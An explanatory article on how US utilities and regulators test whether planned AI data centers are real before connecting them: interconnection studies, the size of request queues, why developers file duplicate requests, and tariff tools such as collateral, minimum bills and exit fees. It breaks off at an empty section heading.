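# How US utilities test whether planned AI data centers are real before connecting them to the grid

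## What did the October 2026 report say, and what does it take to connect a data center?

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Some planned AI data centers would each use as much electricity as a city, and a developer has to ask an electric utility to connect each one to the grid. US utilities have received requests for far more of these projects than anyone will build. In 2025 and 2026, many utilities, state governments and grid operators began asking developers for evidence that a project is serious before promising it power.

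On 21 October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published *How do you know what's real?* (Amir, 2026), which reported that utilities were making AI data centers "prove they exist" before connecting them, and that 50% of planned projects were being "delayed, stalled, or canceled". The demand for proof is well documented. A month earlier, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) described new tariffs (the regulator-approved terms and prices on which a utility serves a class of customers) and other measures against speculative projects. A Reuters review, published by Allwork.Space as *AI Infrastructure Boom Hits A New Bottleneck* (2026), counted requests for more than 700 gigawatts across parts of the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, over ten times what US data centers use today. The 50% figure is less well supported, and *Stop Saying Half of 2026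 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) had disputed a very similar claim in June.

Most of these data centers have no building yet, so utilities want evidence that a project is likely to be built on the named site and at roughly the requested size. In Pennsylvania, an official in the governor's office told Reuters that developers had proposed more than 100 data centers but applied for the necessary permits for only 20. Most of the proposals had neither a source of power nor a customer. Such proposals can still be genuine, because connecting a data center to the grid often takes longer than constructing it, which gives developers good reason to request power before they start building.

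A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a customer uses electricity, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). One gigawatt can supply about a million US homes, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so a 300 MW data center, a plausible size for a new AI project, needs about as much power as 300,000 homes. Utilities in the Southeast used to plan for demand to grow by less than 1% a year, according to a law firm's note in the National Law Review, *AI, Data Centers and Electric Energy* (2025). At 1%, a utility with a peak demand of 5,000 MW would add 50 MW in a year, so a single 300 MW data center would add as much demand as six years of growth.

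### Who takes part

The developer finds the land, arranges permits and financing, and puts up the building. The tenant fills it with computers and pays for their use. The tenant is often a hyperscaler, a very large cloud or AI company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Hyperscalers also develop their own sites. When the developer and tenant are separate companies, the developer may approach the utility long before any tenant has signed.

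The utility owns the local wires and bills customers. In many states it also owns power plants, which makes it "vertically integrated." A state utility commission decides what the utility may charge its retail customers. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market for a whole region. PJM does this for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. The Southeast and most of the West outside California have no grid operator, so utilities there do this work themselves. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, but its rules for connecting power plants do not apply to ERCOT.

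Final authority over connecting a large new customer is less settled than this list suggests. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a study for the US Department of Energy, shows that responsibility depends on the state, the voltage of the connection and whether the customer brings its own generation. Even a 10 MW project in the Midwest may need separate studies from the owners of the local wires and the transmission lines, after which the grid operator checks the result. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of grid engineers, also pointed to a gap that did little harm while demand grew slowly: power plants must meet national reliability standards, but no comparable process yet produces standards for large customers (ESIG, 2026).

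### From inquiry to power

Suppose a developer has an option on farmland near a transmission line and wants 300 MW there for a data center. Interconnection is the process of studying, contracting for and building the link to the grid. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy research nonprofit RMI, divides it into six steps that most regions follow with local variations.

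The process starts with an inquiry, in which the developer tells the utility the project's location, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage and by what date. Above about 20 MW, the neighborhood distribution system is usually too small, so the 300 MW project must connect to the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region. Dominion Energy, the local utility in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, tells customers in *Data Center Requests* that anything above 50 MW will most likely need an extension of the transmission lines and a new substation. Dominion also asks at this stage for a site plan, a letter stating the load, and a load ramp, the schedule on which demand will rise to its full level.

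If the utility thinks the connection may be feasible, the developer files a formal request, often with a fee for the engineering work. The utility then conducts three studies, each more detailed and expensive than the last. In the feasibility study, engineers rely mostly on judgment to estimate a rough cost and date. The system impact study is the most important. Engineers add the 300 MW to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours most likely to cause trouble, such as a summer peak, a winter peak and a mild spring day with little demand. They design a fix for each violation of reliability standards, and on a crowded grid that can mean work far from the site. In the final study, the facilities study, they draw up the construction plans.

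Utilities and grid operators divide the work differently from place to place. In upstate New York, according to National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* (2026), the utility does a first high-level analysis, the state's grid operator runs the system impact study, and the utility then does a facility study. Even at that stage, the scope of work is non-binding, and the cost estimate has a margin of +30% to −15%.

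These studies don't normally determine whether there are enough power plants to serve the new customer, so a project can pass all of them and still face a power shortage. RMI stresses that utilities and grid operators handle generation separately, through power markets or long-range resource plans.

Once the studies are complete, the developer decides whether to sign an interconnection agreement, which sets out who builds what and who pays. In many cases, the developer also posts a large deposit or other financial security. Some utilities spread the commitment over several contracts. Dominion Energy uses three. The first authorizes engineering work, and a customer must secure the site and submit an engineered site plan before requesting it.

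The developer then builds the data center and its internal electrical system, and the utility acquires rights-of-way, orders transformers and breakers, builds the substation and strings the line. After testing, the utility energizes the connection (switches the power on), and the data center begins increasing its demand on the agreed schedule. Many of these tasks overlap. Dominion's customers commonly finish their plans, obtain local permits and build while the utility does its own work.

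### How long it takes

RMI says the whole process takes several months to several years. An ESIG presentation puts the studies alone at 3 to 12 months for vertically integrated utilities outside the grid operators' regions and 6 to 24 months inside those regions. Construction usually takes longer. Kahrl and Frick cite the American Transmission Company, which owns power lines in the Midwest. It expects to spend 6 to 18 months on planning and study and then 18 to 60 months on any job that requires a line extension. If one stage follows the other, the 300 MW project would wait between 2 and 6.5 years.

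Dominion's connection times fall in the same range. Axios (2024) reported that large connections in its territory had typically taken three to four years, until the company added one to three years and the wait grew to as many as seven. The extension applied only to data centers above 100 MW that Dominion had not already evaluated, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*.

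The building itself goes up much faster. The Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, which compares Virginia and Texas, gives 18 to 24 months for a hyperscale data center and 7 to 10 years to plan, approve and build many high-voltage transmission upgrades. New power plants can spend another 4 to 5 years waiting to connect. Its transmission estimate is higher than the American Transmission Company's partly because it covers major upgrades from the first planning study onward, while the company's covers a line extension. A project that needs only a substation and a short line could have power within a few years. But if the same 300 MW load would overload a regional transmission corridor, the building could be finished five years or more before the grid could fully serve it.

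Something similar has already happened in Santa Clara, California, Nvidia's home town, where data centers are waiting for electricity while the city's utility carries out a $450 million upgrade that it expects to complete in 2028 (Fortune, 2025). A new customer ordinarily receives firm service, which obliges the utility to provide enough capacity to meet the customer's demand in every hour of the year. Some utilities now let customers connect sooner if they accept a provisional connection at first, which the utility can cut when the grid is strained. According to Fortune (2026), the shortage is more likely to force customers to choose between waiting years and accepting interruptible power than to cause widespread blackouts.

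Long waits also encourage developers to request power early when it is the slowest part of a project, before the tenant, permits and financing are in place. A utility would look for those three things as signs that the project is real.

### How a utility recovers what it spends

A regulated utility cannot simply raise its prices when its costs go up. It asks its commission for permission to collect a certain sum each year, and the commission builds that sum up from the utility's costs, roughly as follows:

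*Allowed revenue = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (rate of return × value of the investment not yet depreciated)*

The return goes to the lenders and shareholders who financed the equipment. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and substations for the 300 MW project, the equipment will last 40 years, and the utility's commission allows a 7% return. In the first full year, customers owe $5 million for depreciation and $14 million for the return, or $19 million before taxes and upkeep. The annual charge shrinks as the equipment ages, but it continues for 40 years. Other customers may not notice it if the data center opens and covers its share of the costs. If the data center never opens and the $19 million falls on 500,000 households, each pays $38 that year for unneeded equipment.

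How much other customers may have to pay depends on the kind of equipment. RMI explains that the developer normally pays in full for the facilities that tie the site to the grid, because they serve nobody else. Utilities usually treat upgrades to the wider network, such as heavier wires on an existing line, as a benefit to everyone. Under methods that FERC has approved, the cost of these upgrades first goes to the utilities that use the transmission system. State commissions then decide how to divide each utility's share among households, businesses and industry. There is a fair argument for sharing the cost, since a new substation can also protect a neighborhood from blackouts. But the Belfer Center notes that the practice can overburden existing customers if the expected demand fails to appear.

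The financial risk grows further where the utility builds its own power plants. A new plant is built at today's prices and has barely begun to depreciate, so it raises rates more than an old one does. During Joe Biden's presidency, the rating agency Moody's warned in a research report quoted by E&E News that utilities could overbuild for load that "never materializes" or that leaves before the equipment wears out, and that other customers could bear part of the cost. Analysts call these leftover costs stranded costs. Kahrl and Frick point out that they can also arise when a data center opens late or uses less power than it requested.

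Commissions can refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending they judge imprudent. Shareholders then absorb the loss, which gives the utility some reason to be careful. But a utility earns its return on what it builds, so it also has a reason to build more. Martucci lists the utility profit model among the things that complicate efforts to curb speculation.

One remedy is to collect the money earlier. According to the law firm's note, utilities increasingly require large deposits for the substations and transmission upgrades a data center needs, and often refund them later from the data center's electricity payments. A developer who intends to build loses the use of that cash for some years, but the deposit covers at least part of the work if a developer withdraws after construction has begun.

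## Why are there far more requests than data centers that will be built?

A request for power costs little to file, and an early place in the queue of requests waiting for study or connection can be very valuable. Many developers therefore file several requests for each data center they intend to build, and some landowners file without having a customer. A speculative request is one that is unlikely to lead to a data center at the proposed site.

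A Reuters review of 1 September 2026, carried by Allwork.Space, found 700 GW of requests for power, mostly for data centers but also for other very large users. Texas alone had more than 474 GW, about ten times its 2023 figure. Ten of the biggest utilities outside Texas, including AEP Ohio, Southern Company and PPL, reported about 270 GW more in their latest earnings calls. By comparison, US data centers, including crypto miners, drew about 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

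### What the totals count

Utilities have no standard for what to report. Some disclose only projects with signed contracts, and others add inquiries from projects without commitments. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves customers in 11 states, reported both on a 2025 earnings call. Its chief executive, William Fehrman, cited 24 GW of firm customer commitments by the end of the decade and about 190 GW more that other customers wanted to connect, according to Naked Capitalism's *U.S. Utilities Put in a No-Win Position by Phantom Data Centers* (2025). An outsider could fairly put AEP's new demand at 24 GW or 214 GW. PPL, which serves parts of Pennsylvania and Kentucky, had more than 50 GW of data center requests but only about 9 GW in advanced stages, according to Reuters' *US utilities grapple with Big Tech's massive power demands for data centers*.

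These differences make it easy to compare numbers that measure different things. Kahrl and Frick cite more than 180 GW of requests from large customers in the queue at Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, and more than 15 GW at Georgia Power. But the Georgia Power number includes only large customers that have committed to taking service.

Utilities mean different things by "committed." Exelon, a Chicago-based owner of several utilities, cannot own power plants, so it commits only to the transmission upgrades a data center needs and leaves the market to supply the electricity, according to *US power struggle* by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A utility in a state without retail competition has to arrange both. Companies that own only wires account for 51% of the commitments that Wood Mackenzie rates as high-confidence, according to the American Public Power Association,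 so about half of that demand has a commitment for transmission but not for electricity.

The totals also depend on whose requests each count includes. In 2025, Sierra Club's *Fools Gold* counted more than 700 GW from the filings and investor presentations of two dozen utilities. The later Reuters total is similar, but its coverage differed, so the match doesn't mean that requests stayed flat for a year. Techstrong IT reported that Wood Mackenzie's count had reached 1,066 GW by August 2026. Outsiders can't reconcile these totals because, as Hertz-Shargel points out in *US utility large-load pipelines*, utilities don't disclose which projects enter and leave their queues. No one can subtract the duplicates without knowing which requests belong to the same project.

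### Four kinds of excess request

News reports often call the whole surplus "ghost" or "phantom" demand, but the label covers at least four different situations. A utility that confuses them can make expensive mistakes by planning for too much demand or too little.

A developer may ask several utilities to power the same project. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, told St. John in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand* that a developer might approach five or more utilities and build only one data center. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs the grid software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need, because they can't be sure of getting power and permits at any given site. Around Minneapolis and St. Paul, developers had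 proposed at least 11 data center campuses since 2020, but by early 2025 only Meta had started construction. Zachary Ruzycki, who directs resource planning at the Minnesota cooperative Great River Energy, said that some requests could be duplicates but that he had no good way to tell which.

A company can also abandon a site and build the computing capacity elsewhere. OpenAI dropped a 600 MW expansion in Abilene, Texas, and chose to expand at other locations, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). Texas planners lost 600 MW of expected demand, some of which may now appear in another utility's forecast.

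Other requests come from landowners and start-ups with no tenant or no money. Sierra Club, using data from the research firm 451 Research, found at least 50 US developers that were planning data centers above 50 MW but had few or none in operation. These developers accounted for nearly a third of the capacity in that data. For example, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025 and scheduled the first phase for early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis had seen no further news of the campus.

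Inexperience alone is weak evidence that a developer won't build, though. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe Cloudburst, which announced a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025 before securing many of its approvals. They considered its planned opening date unrealistic, but Cloudburst broke ground on a first 50 MW phase that November and won the county's approval in April 2026.

A real data center may ask for more power than it will use. In March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW of large loads to switch on but observed only 3,883 MW operating, or 43%, according to ERCOT slides compiled in lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*. This gap overstates how much excess power customers requested, because some were still filling their buildings. Projects above 300 MW often take much longer than four years to reach their full demand, according to Review Energy's *US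 utilities plan massive 116 GW load growth*. In a project's second year, it is therefore hard to tell whether the customer asked for too much or will eventually need its full allotment.

Finally, a real project may be late. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, expected 100 MW at its New Jersey campus by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated from satellite images that it had about 25 MW in mid-December, after late equipment deliveries and slow installation of the building's electrical and cooling systems. Core Scientific missed its 250 MW target for the same date at its campus in Denton, Texas, after permitting problems, design changes and bad weather. Shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, now threaten even projects backed by big technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*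 (Martucci, 2026). A utility that prepares for a late project will have equipment sitting idle for a while, but if it dismisses the project as phantom demand, it may have too little power when the data center opens.

### Why filing pays

*Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the surplus of requests more to the rules than to deception. A developer can keep requests open for several sites at little cost and decide later which one to build. Industry sources told Reuters that construction cost nearly $12 million per megawatt in 2024, so a 300 MW data center would have cost about $3.6 billion. The minimum study fee under Texas's new law, $100,000, is less than 0.003% of that.

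Where a utility gives priority by filing date, a company that waits until it has financing and permits may end up behind a speculative request filed two years earlier. Stanciuc calls this a good reason to file early, and it applies even to a developer who would rather wait.

Long queues give developers more reason to file requests in several places, and the additional requests lengthen the wait for other projects by taking up engineers' time. In Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*, Jason Carolan, chief innovation officer at the data center company Flexential, said that a couple of years earlier his company could get power almost anywhere within a year. By 2025, it was asking utilities for their plans five to seven years ahead and often negotiating with several at once to see which could deliver first.

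A landowner can profit without building a data center. "Powered land" is a site that comes with a utility contract. In Power Magazine, an energy executive at Flexential called it one of the most valuable assets in development. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf do very well by selling or leasing land that has a grid connection or will soon get one. This can be useful, since the seller deals with the utility before a tenant arrives. But many landowners are competing for the same few tenants. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Latitude Media that technology companies are offered the same project several times and take a while to notice.

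Secrecy makes repeat requests hard to spot. Developers buy land through vaguely named companies and ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, partly to keep competitors and local opponents from learning their plans. Utilities don't share what they know about these searches with one another, according to St. John. Many utilities also have a legal duty to serve customers, so they can't ignore a doubtful request. If a customer has the land and the ability to build, Ruzycki said, "we have to find the assets to serve them."

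### A company that files at five sites

Suppose a company needs one 300 MW data center and doesn't know which of five utilities can connect it soonest. It requests 300 MW from each, adding 1,500 MW to their queues in total. Two years later it picks one site, builds there and withdraws the other four requests. No data center is built for 1,200 MW, or 80%, of the power it requested, even though the company had money, needed a data center and may not have lied to any of the utilities.

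The utilities can't solve this by planning for the average. If each of the five sites has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, the expected demand is 60 MW per site, which adds up to the correct total of 300 MW. But the actual demand will be 300 MW at one site and zero at the other four, so a 60 MW substation would be too small at the chosen site and unneeded at the rest. If all five utilities build for 300 MW, four will have equipment with no customer. Averages work better for planning power plants, which can serve whichever projects in the region go ahead, than for planning a substation at one site.

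Karl Rábago, a consultant and former Texas utility commissioner, explained to Utility Dive why companies behave this way. When a place in the queue costs less than the chance of wanting it is worth, he said, "you'll buy queue positions all day long." A developer gains by filing whenever:

*chance of using the place × value of the place if used > cost of filing*

If a connection at the right site is worth $20 million more to the company than its next-best option, and the company has a one-in-five chance of using it, each place in the queue is worth $4 million on average, 40 times a $100,000 fee. At that fee, it pays to file for any site with more than a 1-in-200 chance of being used, and the company will keep adding sites until the next one falls below that. A landowner can use the same rule, replacing the chance of building with the chance of finding a buyer.

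By the same rule, the company would drop its one-in-five sites if a request cost more than $4 million. It would still pay up to $18 million for a site it was 90% sure of, so a price between the two would separate the serious request from the hedges. The relevant cost is what the developer loses by withdrawing. If the utility refunded a $4 million deposit in full after a year, the company would lose only the use of the money, or $320,000 at 8% interest, so it would keep filing at all five sites.

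Some surplus requests would remain even with well-chosen prices, and they may be useful. Power plant developers also file many requests they don't complete, and about 80% of projects withdraw, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*, which describes a Berkeley Lab study. The lab's researchers thought this could be a sign of healthy competition for the best sites, but warned that very low completion rates drain transmission companies' resources and could point to excessive speculation where entry is cheap. The same is probably true of data centers. A company that compares two or three sites may find one where the grid has spare capacity, but the search becomes wasteful when utilities spend months studying sites the company never seriously expected to use.

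### How much of the demand is speculative?

Most published estimates put the doubtful share well above half, but they don't all measure the same thing. For Texas, Knuhtsen and colleagues classed about 76% of the demand that ERCOT was assessing in April 2026 as phantom (311 GW of more than 410 GW). Their firm tracks individual projects, checking permit filings and utility records against satellite images. It generally treats a project as past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits.

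Checking each site is better than counting press releases, but outsiders can't fully verify the result because SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and keeps part of its method private. The check could also underrate a serious developer that uses a shell company to hide its identity. The remaining 99 GW is still far from a forecast of what will be built, since it exceeds the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, about 85 GW.

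The most widely quoted national figure is Wood Mackenzie's 28%. Techstrong IT presented it as the share of the 1,066 GW that utilities will ultimately supply, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) concluded that more than two-thirds might never appear. But the figure seems to measure only high-confidence commitments, which Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) puts at 303 GW, or 28% of 1,066 GW. Connelly's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* (2026) gives nearly the same total, with 195 GW under signed construction or supply agreements and another 107 GW in advanced discussions.

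So the 28% appears to describe how far requests had advanced by early 2026. As a forecast of what developers will build, it may be too high or too low. Hertz-Shargel cautions that even committed projects face regulatory changes, supply problems and rising prices. But early requests can also advance quickly. The capacity in advanced discussions nearly tripled in one quarter, from 37 GW to 107 GW, according to the American Public Power Association. Signed agreements alone cover 18% of the 1,066 GW. Even the 303 GW is almost five times what US data centers drew in 2025, so a utility can discard most of its queue and still face more demand than it can easily serve.

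The share of credible projects varies widely by region. Connelly classes 86% of the Texas pipeline as speculative or in early study, ten points more than the share SemiAnalysis calls phantom. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, since a sound project that filed last month is still in early study. In PJM, Connelly rates over a third of the pipeline as high-confidence. Techstrong IT mentions reports that about half of PJM's applications are credible but doesn't say who made the estimate or how.

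People who handle the requests give similar or lower odds. The New Jersey utility PSE&G expected only 10% to 20% of its 9.4 GW pipeline, or roughly 0.9 to 1.9 GW, to connect, according to Energy Central's *PSE&G large load pipeline jumps 47%, to 9.4 GW*. Atkinson told Utility Dive that the country had, conservatively, five to ten times more requests than data centers under construction. Both figures are informed judgments. Atkinson's is based on the number of requests rather than megawatts, so a 20 MW project counts as much as a 1,000 MW one, and her requests include good projects that haven't started construction.

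Recorded withdrawals look much lower. Brian Fitzsimons, whose company GridUnity sells software for processing requests, told Latitude Media that applicants had canceled nearly 30% of the applications that one of the largest US utilities received in 2024. A public database, Interconnection.fyi, listed 162 withdrawals among 521 requests, or 31%, but it covered only a few areas and left out many old projects. Both figures probably understate how many requests will eventually drop out. When Fitzsimons spoke in early 2025, many of the 2024 applicants had not yet had to choose a site or commit much money.

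BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that the pipeline of data center requests at AEP's Ohio utility fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after a new tariff required financial commitments. The developers behind at least 17 GW of requests, more than half the total, decided they weren't worth the new price. This is stronger evidence than an expert's guess, because the developers had to decide whether to commit money based on their own estimate of their chances. But the drop doesn't show how many of the lost requests were duplicates, how many came from start-ups without money, and how many were real projects that moved to a cheaper state.

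## What counts as proof that a project is real?

Utilities judge a request by the developer's readiness and financial commitment. Land, permits and a tenant show that the developer has already done part of the work. Fees, collateral and long contracts put the developer's money at risk, which makes it expensive to hold a place for a data center that will probably never open. A utility needs both kinds of evidence, because a landowner may have a site but no funding, and a rich company can pay for several sites and use only one.

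The financial terms mostly appear in large-load tariffs, which apply only above a minimum size. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle Group studied 55 of these tariffs and found minimums from less than 1 MW to 150 MW, according to Utility Dive's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026). A developer could try to stay below the minimum by splitting a data center into smaller ones on neighboring sites. Many tariffs therefore add the sites' loads together, as RMI's *Large Energy Users Want Power* explains.

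### Evidence of readiness

Site control means that the developer has documents showing it owns the land, leases it, or holds an option, which is a paid right to buy or lease the land later. This requirement shows that the developer could build at the site, and it screens out requests for land the developer has no right to use. But a landowner without a tenant passes automatically, and so does a company that buys options on five sites for one data center. If each option cost $500,000, a place in the queue would cost $600,000 including a $100,000 study fee, far less than the $4 million that a one-in-five chance of using it was worth in the earlier example. Site control also doesn't show how much power the project will use or when it will open.

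Permits are better evidence than land, because a developer usually has to submit plans for a particular site to get them. Most of the proposals in Pennsylvania had not even reached the application stage. But a local permit doesn't show that anyone will pay for the building.

Some rules require a developer to disclose whether it has requested power for the same project elsewhere. Texas has adopted one, and Kahrl and Frick include such rules among 41 possible ways to manage large connections. This is the only requirement that directly targets duplicates. If a developer requests 300 MW at each of five sites for one project, honest disclosure would keep planners from counting it as 1,500 MW, although it wouldn't tell them which site the developer will choose. The developer itself may not know whether its requests are duplicates. A hyperscaler that requests 300 MW in Ohio and 300 MW in Georgia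 may want both, or may take whichever comes first.

A utility can't verify a developer's answer about duplicate requests without seeing the requests made to other utilities. A grid operator can see requests from many utilities in its region. When local utilities ask PJM to add large customers to its demand forecast, the process includes a check for duplicates, a review by retail regulators and another by a consultant, according to Kahrl and Frick. This process still wouldn't reveal a matching request in Texas, which is outside PJM's territory.

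Disclosing the owner also helps a utility find duplicate requests that one parent company has filed through several shell companies. Disclosing the tenant mainly exposes landowners and start-ups that don't have one. A signed lease is probably the strongest evidence of readiness, because the tenant has agreed to pay for a particular building. A letter of interest is much weaker, because a tenant can send one to every developer it talks to. A hyperscaler that builds for itself is its own tenant, so the utility can't tell from the tenant's name which of its sites the company will use.

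A utility that promises to keep these names from a developer's competitors can't compare them with neighboring utilities' lists. *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)* (Lindemann, 2026) reports that AEP Ohio's definition of the customer includes a financial sponsor that co-signs the agreement. This partly avoids the problem by giving the utility a second party to bill, even if it doesn't learn who the tenant is.

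Construction milestones are dated steps such as obtaining permits, ordering transformers and pouring foundations. Requiring them can screen out duplicate requests and unfunded projects, because few companies would pour foundations at five sites for one data center. But the strongest evidence comes last, often after the utility has had to order its own equipment. An early milestone, such as a permit application, comes in time but costs the developer little, so it is weaker evidence. Milestones also don't stop developers from requesting too much power, and they are hardest on real projects that run late.

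### Money at risk

Paying a study fee shows that the developer has some money and enough interest to spend it. Utilities rarely publish a fixed price and more often bill the actual cost of the study, according to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*. AEP Ohio is an exception and charges $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000, depending on the size of the request.

Such fees pay for the engineers' time but deter few requests. The earlier example assumed that the right site was worth $20 million more than the next-best option. Even if it were worth only $2 million more, a 1-in-5 chance of using the place would be worth $400,000, four times a $100,000 fee. The fee would deter only requests with less than a 1-in-20 chance of success.

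A credit check shows whether a customer could pay its bills. Start-ups with no money fail it unless they find a backer, but a company with excellent credit can pass it at every site it is considering. Utilities usually accept security in place of a strong rating. AEP Ohio, for example, asks for an A- rating or else cash, collateral or a guarantee, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff* (2025).

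Collateral is cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer doesn't pay. RMI found that utilities commonly set it at 12 to 24 times the customer's largest monthly bill or estimated minimum charge. Dominion instead requires $1.5 million per megawatt, or $450 million for a 300 MW data center.

A customer that keeps its promises doesn't lose the $450 million, but it still pays to post it. If a bank charged 2% a year for a letter of credit, the customer would pay $9 million a year, more than twice what the one-in-five place is worth, so it would give up the site. CoBank reports that Dominion waives up to 70% of the requirement for customers with strong credit. With the full waiver, a customer would post $135 million and pay $2.7 million a year at the same 2%, so it could hold the place for a year and still expect to gain. Large collateral requirements therefore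 deter start-ups more than hyperscalers. Developers usually post collateral only after the studies, so it may not save the engineers any work.

Some utilities make the customer pay for new equipment in advance. The New York Municipal Power Agency charges the full cost of any new facilities, then refunds up to a tenth of it after each full year of service, for ten years. Each refund can't exceed what the customer paid that year in charges other than electricity supply. A customer that paid for a $50 million substation could get back up to $5 million a year if it used enough power, but would get nothing if it never opened. CoBank says most such payments are nonrefundable.

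#### Contracts, minimum bills and exit fees

A long contract with a minimum bill makes the customer pay for most of its contracted power even if the power goes unused. Ordinary commercial and industrial contracts often run one to three years, according to CoBank. Among the large-load tariffs in the Berkeley Lab and Brattle sample, the median minimum contract length was five years for tariffs proposed before 2025 and 12 years for later ones, the American Public Power Association reports. Minimums still range from five years at Entergy Louisiana to 20 years in a proposal from El Paso Electric.

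Suppose the 300 MW data center signs for 12 years with an 80% minimum. Suppose also that the utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand, slightly less than El Paso Electric charges large data centers outside summer, according to Kahrl and Frick. The customer would owe:

*300,000 kW × 80% × $10 × 12 months = $28.8 million a year*

Over the full term, that comes to about $346 million. A landowner with no tenant would have no income to pay it.

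Minimum bills are also the main defense against real data centers that request too much power. If the data center in this example used only 200 MW, it would still pay for 240 MW, or $4.8 million a year for demand it didn't use. If it used 240 MW, it would pay nothing extra, so an 80% minimum lets a customer request 25% more than it needs at no cost. RMI adds that the minimum does little to protect other customers if the demand charge is too low to reflect the cost of serving a large data center.

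Tri-State, a power supplier owned by electric cooperatives in the West, is stricter. It requires new customers to keep their demand within 5% of their projections for each of the next three years and charges them for significant deviations. That could discourage customers from inflating their projections, but construction delays can also make a projection wrong.

An exit fee is what a customer pays to end its contract early. If it equaled three years of minimum bills, it would be $86.4 million for the 300 MW data center. A company with a one-in-five chance of using the site would have a four-in-five chance of paying that fee, an expected cost of $69 million for a place worth $4 million, so it wouldn't sign. A company that was 90% sure would expect to pay $8.6 million for a place worth $18 million, so it might. An exit fee can therefore separate serious projects from hedges much better than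 a study fee, but only among customers that can pay it. To address the risk that some can't, Michigan's regulators required Consumers Energy's large customers to post collateral equal to half their exit fee, which would be about $43 million here.

Many contracts let customers reduce their capacity by up to about 20% without a fee if they give notice. This lets honest customers correct mistakes and frees capacity for others, but it also means that requesting more than they need costs customers less. Some utilities let a customer transfer its capacity to another company. A speculator might hope to profit from this, although according to CoBank, utilities often require that they approve the transfer, that the buyer pass a credit check and that the buyer agree to take over the payments.

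### How common each requirement is

The most widely cited list of these tariffs is the *Database of Emerging Large Load Tariffs (DELTa)*, which the nonprofit Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA) runs with the NC Clean Energy Technology Center at North Carolina State University. At the end of March 2026, it held 77 tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities in 36 states, according to Lindemann and Haynes in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Regulators had approved 51, and 26 were awaiting a decision.

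Newer counts differ in what they include. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, found in September that 25 states had approved at least one large-load tariff and seven more were considering one (*Large Load Projects and Tariffs*, 2026). That is four fewer states than in SEPA's database, which also includes some public utilities and cooperatives. Utility Dive reported that the data company Halcyon had cataloged 264 filings by 17 August, including some involving factories and other large industrial customers.

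Published counts for single years differ too. Lindemann and Haynes give 29 approvals in 2025, compared with 14 from 2018 through 2024. Latitude Media (2025), also using SEPA data, reported 46 new tariffs in 2025, including some still awaiting approval. CoBank counts 53 proposed or approved for 2025. It also gives 20 approvals in 2024 alone, which is inconsistent with Lindemann and Haynes's 14 for the seven years through 2024. In all of these counts, most of the tariffs date from 2025 or later.

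RMI reviewed 65 tariffs from Halcyon's list. These are not the same as the 65 entries in SEPA's database in late 2025. The table compares RMI's results with CoBank's analysis of SEPA's database when it had 77 entries.

| Requirement | SEPA database, 77 entries | RMI review, 65 tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral or proof of credit | 44 (57%) | 37 (57%) |
| Exit fee | Not given | 31 (48%) |
| Minimum bill | 33 (43%) | 24 (37%) |
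| Customer pays for studies | About 40% | Not given |
| Minimum contract length | Not given | 22 (34%) |
| Load ramp | Not given | 22 (34%) |
| Transfer of unused capacity | Not given | 12 (18%) |

Berkeley Lab and Brattle found that some of these terms were much more common. Minimum contract lengths, minimum bills and collateral each appeared in more than two-thirds of the tariffs they examined. Their sample was a smaller selection from Halcyon's list, which may explain part of the gap. Tariffs also don't contain every condition a customer has to meet. For instance, Alabama Power can require customers above 30 MW to sign special contracts with terms like these, according to the Edison Electric Institute.

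Neither RMI nor CoBank counts requirements for site control or for disclosing duplicate requests, owners and tenants. Utilities and states can put these requirements in their connection procedures instead of their tariffs, so counting tariffs doesn't reliably show how common they are. Experts told Utility Dive in 2026 that it was too soon to know whether the tariffs work as intended.

### Three hard cases

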